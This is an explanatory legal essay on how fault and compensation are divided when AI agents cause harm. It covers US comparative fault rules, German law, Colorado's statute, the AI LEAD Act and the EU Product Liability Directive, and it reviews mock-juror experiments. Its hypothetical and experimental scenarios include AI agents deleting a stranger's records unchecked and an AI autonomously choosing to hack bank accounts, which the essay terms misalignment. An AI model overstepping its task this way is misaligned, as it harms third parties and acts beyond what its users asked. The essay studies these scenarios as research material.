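Many states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole amount only if its share of the fault is above a threshold, often 51 per cent. The deployer would then owe up to $90,000 and the user at most $35,000. If the jury had assigned the deployer 49 per cent of the fault, the photographer would have borne the bankrupt user's share. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, which is why Tesla owes only its 33 per cent of the compensation in the Benavides case.

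A few states, including Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, still generally bar victims from recovering damages if they were even slightly careless. Most others bar them only if their share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 per cent. Those thresholds matter most to users who sue over their own losses. If PocketOS's data had stayed lost, a jury might well have put more than half the fault on PocketOS itself, because of the exposed key and the missing backup.

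Several liability works badly when a criminal has used the agent. Suppose a jury puts a hacker at 80 per cent and the deployer with careless safeguards at 20 per cent. If nobody can find the hacker, the victim recovers only a fifth of the loss, although the safeguards were meant to stop hackers. The American Restatement's volume on apportionment therefore holds a defendant liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own if it failed to protect someone from a specific deliberate wrong. Not every state follows this rule.

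### The German Civil Code

Under section 840 of the German Civil Code, people who are responsible for the same harm are joint debtors, whatever their share of the fault. The victim can demand full compensation from any of them but can collect it only once. Section 426 then divides the loss among the debtors equally unless something else determines their shares. In accident cases, courts usually look at how much each party contributed to the harm. If one debtor can't pay, the others have to cover that share.

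Section 254 covers cases where the victim was also at fault. The judge reduces the compensation after weighing the circumstances, above all which side mainly caused the harm. A victim who was 60 per cent at fault can still recover 40 per cent of the loss, but a judge may refuse the claim altogether if the victim's fault far outweighs the defendant's.

The section also covers victims who failed to prevent or limit their loss, for example by not keeping backups. In 2003 a higher regional court in Hamm rejected a company's claim for data lost during work on its computers, because the company had badly neglected its backups. The timber supplier should recover more, because the company in Hamm knew that a technician was about to work on its machines, whereas the supplier had no reason to expect a customer's software to erase its records. If a judge held the supplier a quarter responsible, it would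 recover €45,000 of its €60,000 loss.

When several people were independently careless and the victim was careless too, the Federal Court of Justice compares the victim with each of them separately and then looks at the case as a whole. In the photographer's case, the deployer's 55 parts against her 10 come to about 85 per cent, so she can get at most $84,615 from the deployer. The user's 35 parts against her 10 come to about 78 per cent, so she can get at most $77,778 from the user. She can't collect more than $90,000 in total.

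If the user is bankrupt, she therefore receives $84,615 and bears $15,385 herself. She and the deployer share the missing $35,000 in proportion to their fault, which seems fairer than putting it all on one of them. Some American states have a similar rule. German judges make an exception if the defendants' carelessness had already combined into a single danger before the victim's own carelessness played a part. They then treat the defendants as one party, so the deployer owes the full $90,000. A missing approval step and a careless connection to the archive might well count as one danger.

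If the user's employee was careless too, the photographer could also sue the employee. Under German labour case law, an employee who was only slightly careless at work can normally make the employer cover the whole amount, while one who was grossly careless usually has to pay most or all of it.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Nguyen and colleagues think the split between developer and deployer should mainly be settled by contract, because both are usually companies that can negotiate. This argument is less convincing for a small software company, which normally has to accept a large laboratory's standard terms.

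The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates how the loss is divided for one kind of claim. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 act that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

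Like the EU's AI Act, the statute uses "deployer" for the business that uses the system. Suppose a landlord uses an agent to rank applicants for a flat, and the agent discriminates against people of one ethnic origin. If a rejected applicant sues under the state's discrimination laws, the court has to divide liability between the landlord and the software's developer according to their relative fault. The statute creates no new joint and several liability, so unless existing law provides for it, the applicant bears the risk that one of them can't pay.

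The developer is liable only if the landlord used the software in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the developer sold it only for scheduling viewings, the landlord alone is liable under this provision for using it to choose tenants. This test is more predictable than one based on foreseeable misuse, but it is also more favorable to developers, who can often foresee uses they never intended. A developer can't avoid liability just by writing narrow instructions, because its advertising counts too.

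The rule would not help the timber supplier, whose records had nothing to do with a decision about a person.

### The AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule

US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a federal claim against developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and dangerous defects. If the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise can't be held liable, the deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed.

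If a bankrupt laboratory's defective model caused the photographer's entire loss, a deployer that had done nothing wrong could owe all of it. The deployer could claim the money back from the laboratory, but a claim against a bankrupt company is worth little. The argument for the rule is that the deployer, unlike the victim, chose the supplier. But the rule would also give deployers a reason to avoid small or foreign developers, however good their models are.

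Conversely, if the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the deployer on request, unless the deployer substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A business whose only fault was supervising the agent carelessly could leave the case, and the victim would have to sue it under state law. The software company in the supplier case would probably not benefit from this rule, because the bill's definition of "developer" includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system.

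The drafting is unclear about shared fault. If the developer and deployer both contributed, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. But joint and several liability normally makes a party liable for more than its own portion, so a court would have to decide which rule applies. In the photographer's case, the decision could determine whether she bears $10,000 or $45,000.

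Unlike most product liability law, the bill covers financial injury. But it gives individuals and government lawyers the right to sue and does not mention companies, so the timber supplier might still have no claim under it.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into their own law, and Germany's revised Product Liability Act is due to take effect on 9 December, according to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*. A victim must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and software supplied over the internet, according to the recitals to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024).

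Suppose the patient whose AI agent controlled her insulin pump was injured after a hacker exploited a security hole in it. The pump company is liable as the maker of the whole product, including defective parts that it built in. The laboratory is also liable if its model was defective and made the pump defective. She can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can seek a share from the other under national law. The laboratory has a defence if the defect lay in the pump's design, for example because the company set no upper limit on the dose.

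The hacker's crime does not reduce what the companies owe her. In a criminal case against an engineer, a German judge would have to ask whether the hacker's freely chosen act ended the engineer's responsibility. Under the directive, this question doesn't arise once she has shown that the defect was a cause of her injury. A judge may reduce her compensation if she was careless, for instance by not installing a security update.

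Her claim is also easier to prove. If she presents enough evidence to make it plausible, the companies must disclose the relevant evidence they hold. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and she shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, the court must presume what she has shown to be likely. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

The directive protects people, not companies. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not property used only for work, data used even partly for work, or purely financial loss. The timber supplier and the photographer would therefore get nothing for their records. Someone whose agent wiped their family photos could claim the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup existed.

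The directive also does not cover money that an agent sends to the wrong account. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses.

These gaps are part of a wider dispute over whether the EU should revive the AI liability rules it abandoned in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the case for new legislation. A Green member quoted in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in your house. The directive already covers an exploding charger, but it leaves out businesses like the timber supplier, which are the harder case for lawmakers.

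### Shifting the cost by contract

Companies can still move the cost between themselves after the victim has been paid, often through an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse someone for a liability. Suppose the user in the photographer's case had agreed to indemnify the deployer for every claim arising from its use of the agent. Under joint and several liability, the photographer could collect $90,000 from the deployer, which could then recover all of it from the user, even though the jury had blamed the deployer more. If the user were bankrupt, the deployer would bear the $90,000 itself.

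The photographer never signed that contract, so its indemnity and any cap on liability don't affect her claim. Under the EU directive, companies can't exclude their liability to an injured person, even in a contract that person signed.

The law also restricts some agreements between the companies. Colorado's statute voids clauses that make one company pay for another's own unlawful discrimination. It makes an exception for a developer that gave the required information if the deployer used its software in a way the developer had not intended. Companies may still insure themselves. The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits on liability in a developer's contract with a deployer unenforceable. In Germany, nobody can exclude liability in advance for their own intentional wrongs.

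The EU directive is more generous to small software firms. A company that builds a small firm's component into its product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm if the component is defective. The injured person can still sue the small firm directly, so the agreement helps it only if she claims from the larger company.

Since 2023, large AI developers have offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims over their models' output. These generally don't cover other harms, such as an agent deleting a stranger's records, so a deployer that wants that cover has to negotiate it separately. No contract can transfer criminal guilt, so if a court convicts the hospital's engineer, an employer that promised to cover all losses may pay the family's compensation, but the engineer still bears the conviction.

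## How do ordinary people divide the blame?

Many of the people who apply these legal tests are not lawyers. In American injury trials, jurors usually decide who was careless and what percentage of the fault each party bears. English juries decide serious criminal cases, while judges sitting alone hear almost all civil claims. In Germany, judges also decide ordinary civil claims, but lay judges vote alongside professional ones in many criminal trials. In the smallest of these mixed courts, two lay judges can outvote the one professional judge.

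Many legal systems also assume that central terms such as intention mean much the same in court as in ordinary speech (Güver and Kneer, 2023, *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*). If ordinary people treat an AI's choice like a person's, that may affect verdicts even though the law treats the two differently.

### When the user orders the crime and when the AI chooses it

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with about 690 people in the UK and the US. Participants read about a fictional AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank and caused millions of dollars in losses. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the harm. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that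 party.

In the misuse version, the user ordered the AI to make money by breaking into accounts. In another version he asked it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose hacking. In a third he merely mentioned his political plans, and the AI decided by itself to seek money and influence. The last two are cases of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals or uses means that nobody asked for. A later experiment added a careless developer to the first two versions. These are the average ratings for causing the losses:

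| Version | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | Not in the story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | Not in the story |
| AI chooses the goal and the means | 48 | 78 | Not in the story |
| User orders the hacking, developer knew from tests that the AI could attack banks | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking, developer skipped proper tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |

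Psychologists express such gaps in standard deviations and conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. In the first version, the user scored higher than the AI by 0.52 for causation and 0.96 for blame. The AI scored higher than the user by 0.69 and 0.48 in the second version, and by 0.58 and 0.44 in the third. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well as its means made no significant difference.

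The wording probably contributed to these results. In the second version, participants read that the AI "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack. In a trial, the claimant's lawyer would dispute that description and argue that a company had released a program without proper limits.

### The distant developer and the divided AI

Earlier research had found that people usually give less causal weight to those further from the harm. The developer was far from the harm, but participants still rated it almost as high as the malicious user. When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the developer (82) more than the AI (68) or the user (36), even though the user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

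Carro and Lagnado conclude that a developer's presence draws responsibility away from the user but not from the AI, since the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 38 when a developer was added. But the developer may account for only about four points of that drop. The version that produced the 51 included the user's explanation that he wanted money for a political campaign, and the version with the developer did not. In the first experiment, which mentioned neither the campaign nor a developer, the user's rating was 42.

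The last experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78, the language model 69 and the user 25. The user's rating was 17 points below even the 42 he received in the first experiment for the same request. The split made little difference when he had ordered the hacking. A user's lawyer could exploit this by describing an agent as a long chain of parts, but neither legal tradition treats a request as less careless because the agent has two components. The tool's higher rating might also count against the deployer, who usually supplies the tools, though participants rated components, not companies.

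Participants also departed from the but-for test, under which a court would ask only whether this hack would have happened without this user. When the story included a developer that had knowingly released a dangerous system, they rated how likely the losses would have been without the malicious user's order at 59 out of 100, compared with about 24 when the story left the developer out. Perhaps they thought that some other customer would have given the same order.

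### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to what American jurors do. They recruited 199 people in the US as mock jurors and taught them to look for a lack of care, a but-for link and foreseeable harm, using the example of a surgeon who does not wash his hands. Each juror then read two of four scenarios, each with a loss of $100,000:

- A fan shared fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
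- A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI's advice to see a doctor and damaged his kidneys by following a friend's suggestion to fast.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduced long excerpts for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix his slow website, and it deleted the records of a shop that shared his server. The shop's owner had ignored two emails recommending a free backup.

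The last scenario resembles the timber supplier's case, down to the missing backup.

In the first round, jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the AI and the company that had developed and deployed it. Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed an attention check in both scenarios, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault at least once. The AI received some fault in 40 per cent of answers about the novel and 37 per cent of those about the deleted records, but much less often in the other two scenarios, where the company had not contributed to the harm. Believing that AI systems can plan or feel pain was at most weakly linked to blaming them. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the records without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35 per cent but added, much as a court would, that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

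In the second round, Nguyen and colleagues told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault. The jurors then had to divide the whole 100 per cent between the victim, the company and the user. One juror's answers about the novel show how the AI's share can move:

| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the company took the AI's whole share | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 |
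| If the other three shares grew in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | 0 |
| The juror's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | 0 |

The proportional figures come from dividing each of the three shares by 85, the total without the AI, and multiplying by 100. If each defendant owed only its own share, the author would receive $75,000 under the juror's second answer, rather than the $90,000 he would have received if the company had taken the AI's share. The company would pay $30,000 instead of $55,000.

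Jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 answers. The first measure counts any of that fault that jurors moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. They did this in 71 answers, moving some to the victim alone in 23, the user alone in 31 and both in 17. The second measure counts only shares that grew by more than proportional scaling would explain. Nguyen and colleagues excluded two answers in which the AI had received all the fault, because the other parties had no shares to scale. By this measure, the victim or the user received extra fault in 26 of the remaining 95.

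The figure of 71 depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does. That view goes further than ordinary negligence law, and Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to it. The 26 answers don't depend on that view and are harder to defend on legal grounds, since learning that an AI can't be at fault is no reason to think an author more careless. But they are only about 7 per cent of the 389 answers that passed the check. The study also had no comparison group that simply answered the same questions twice, so some of the changes may be second thoughts.

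### Do jurors adjust the percentages to reach a result?

Nguyen and colleagues expected jurors who knew about a liability threshold, such as the 51 per cent rule, to adjust their percentages of blame in the victim's favour. In the third round, they explained one of four threshold rules to some jurors and rules without thresholds to the rest. An on-screen calculator showed all the jurors what their percentages meant in dollars.

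Jurors moved across a threshold in only 10 of 258 answers under the threshold rules and 3 of 131 answers in the comparison group. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but together the rules made an outcome on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

A few jurors moved a party's share of the blame across a threshold that changed the compensation. One raised the company's share from 10 per cent to exactly 51, the point at which it would owe the author's full compensation. The juror assumed that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the scenario did not suggest. Another lowered a victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save the claim, and gave almost the same reasons as before. According to Nguyen and colleagues, none of the jurors who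 explained such a change acknowledged the rule or its effect on the money.

They propose that careless deployers and users of generative AI should be jointly and severally liable, and argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault by a company to trigger the rule. The results support this only tentatively, because the estimates for single rules are imprecise. For the 51 per cent rule, the interval runs from a small fall to a rise of almost 15 points. The proposal would also not help victims who take on the AI's share.

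### Do people treat an AI's choice as a free act?

A good way to test how people divide blame is to keep the first person's conduct the same and change only who acts next. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) did this with 307 people in the US, Japan and Germany. In the study's story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was human and others that it was an AI.

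Participants in all three countries held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI than when the pilot was human, which broadly fits the rule about free acts. The gap was 0.58 standard deviations in the US, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. When the pilot was human, the general's average rating in the US and Germany was not clearly above the middle of the scale. Unlike the law, participants also held the AI morally responsible, and in the US and Germany the AI's average rating was clearly above the middle of the scale.

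In the bank experiments, participants' judgments were closest to the law in cases of misuse. Under the law, a user who orders a hack commits the crime himself, and participants gave him the highest rating.

Participants were also lenient toward the user who asked only for money. The law would probably clear him too, but for a different reason. An ordinary request for money creates no legally disapproved risk, whatever the AI does with it. The difference matters when the user has been careless, for example by giving the agent his employer's banking passwords despite a warning. A juror who thinks the AI's decision replaces the user's would excuse him, but a court should not.

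The developer's high ratings are harder to match with doctrine. Participants gave it 78 even when the user had freely ordered the hacking, but the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. Under both German criminal law and the American Restatement, the developer could be responsible for that despite the user's crime. Carro and Lagnado did not include a careful developer, so their results can't show whether people would clear one.

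Criminal law also requires each defendant to be judged separately, which people may find difficult. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blaming one party more led participants to blame the other less, whether the parties were humans or machines. That is appropriate when jurors divide a civil loss, but in a criminal trial it could lead them to acquit a guilty engineer because a user behaved worse.

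The pattern is not universal. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes two experiments with 780 people about a hospital AI that wrongly gives low priority to a patient, who then dies. When the system was poorly designed, participants blamed the hospital's board and IT staff more, but they did not blame the nurse who operated it any less. This fits the criminal-law rule, but also shows how an operator can become a moral crumple zone even when people recognise the designers' fault. Participants judged the nurse about equally whether she had to approve each decision or could only step in.

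People seem to recognise that responsibility requires a real choice, at least when they judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone, and those who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than those who had two, four or six to choose from. An employee whose screen offers little more than an "approve" button may also feel less responsible, and the law likewise does not treat a routine click as a free act.

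### Would German lay judges reason in the same way?

Some evidence comes from Germany, but it concerns morality rather than guilt. The German group in Kneer and Christen's experiment had 117 members. In *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,653 Germans about doctors who received help with a diagnosis from either an AI or a human colleague. Respondents tended to hold the AI morally responsible too. Participants were not asked in either experiment whether a company had created a disapproved risk or whether that risk had materialized in the harm. *Experimental Jurisprudence and Doctrinal Reasoning* (2025), a chapter on German criminal law, notes that experimental jurisprudence has not focused on German lawyers' doctrinal reasoning.

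A public event in Munich came closer to a trial. According to the local news site Secret München, actors played the lawyers, witnesses and defendants, and the audience voted on who was responsible for a self-driving car accident. The audience heard evidence before voting, but the event was not a controlled experiment.

Unexamined intuition has less influence in German procedure than in American jury trials. Professional judges deliberate with the lay judges and can explain the doctrine to them. When the court convicts, it must give written reasons that a higher court can check. American jurors usually assign percentages of fault without giving reasons.

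### What could a judge tell the jury?

A real American verdict form would not normally list the AI as a party at fault. Nguyen and colleagues invited jurors to blame the AI and then withdrew the option, so nobody knows whether jurors who never had that option would still put extra fault on victims. The safest course is for the judge to explain at the start that an AI can't be at fault. Telling jurors that AI systems have no feelings would probably achieve little, because beliefs about AI feelings are only weakly linked to blame.

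A more useful jury instruction would ask who should have prevented the AI's action and who could have. Mock jurors already reason this way. When they judged that two parties had both caused a harm unintentionally, but that one had more of a duty or ability to prevent it, they gave that party at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent if the shares had been shuffled at random. The judge could add that the victim's share must depend only on what the victim did. California's ban on the rogue-agent defence would support telling jurors that a company can't escape liability merely because its AI acted autonomously. The judge should also say that the AI's action does not by itself prove that the company was careless.

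Nobody has tested these instructions in a trial over an AI agent, and the experiments are a poor substitute. Their participants were mostly paid online volunteers who read a few paragraphs. Nguyen and colleagues accepted only people with a university degree, and 94 of the 312 who opened the survey did not finish it. Participants in the two main experiments did not hear witnesses or opposing lawyers, and they did not deliberate as a jury. Deliberation might correct a juror who assigns the AI's share of the blame to the victim, or it might spread the mistake to the whole jury.
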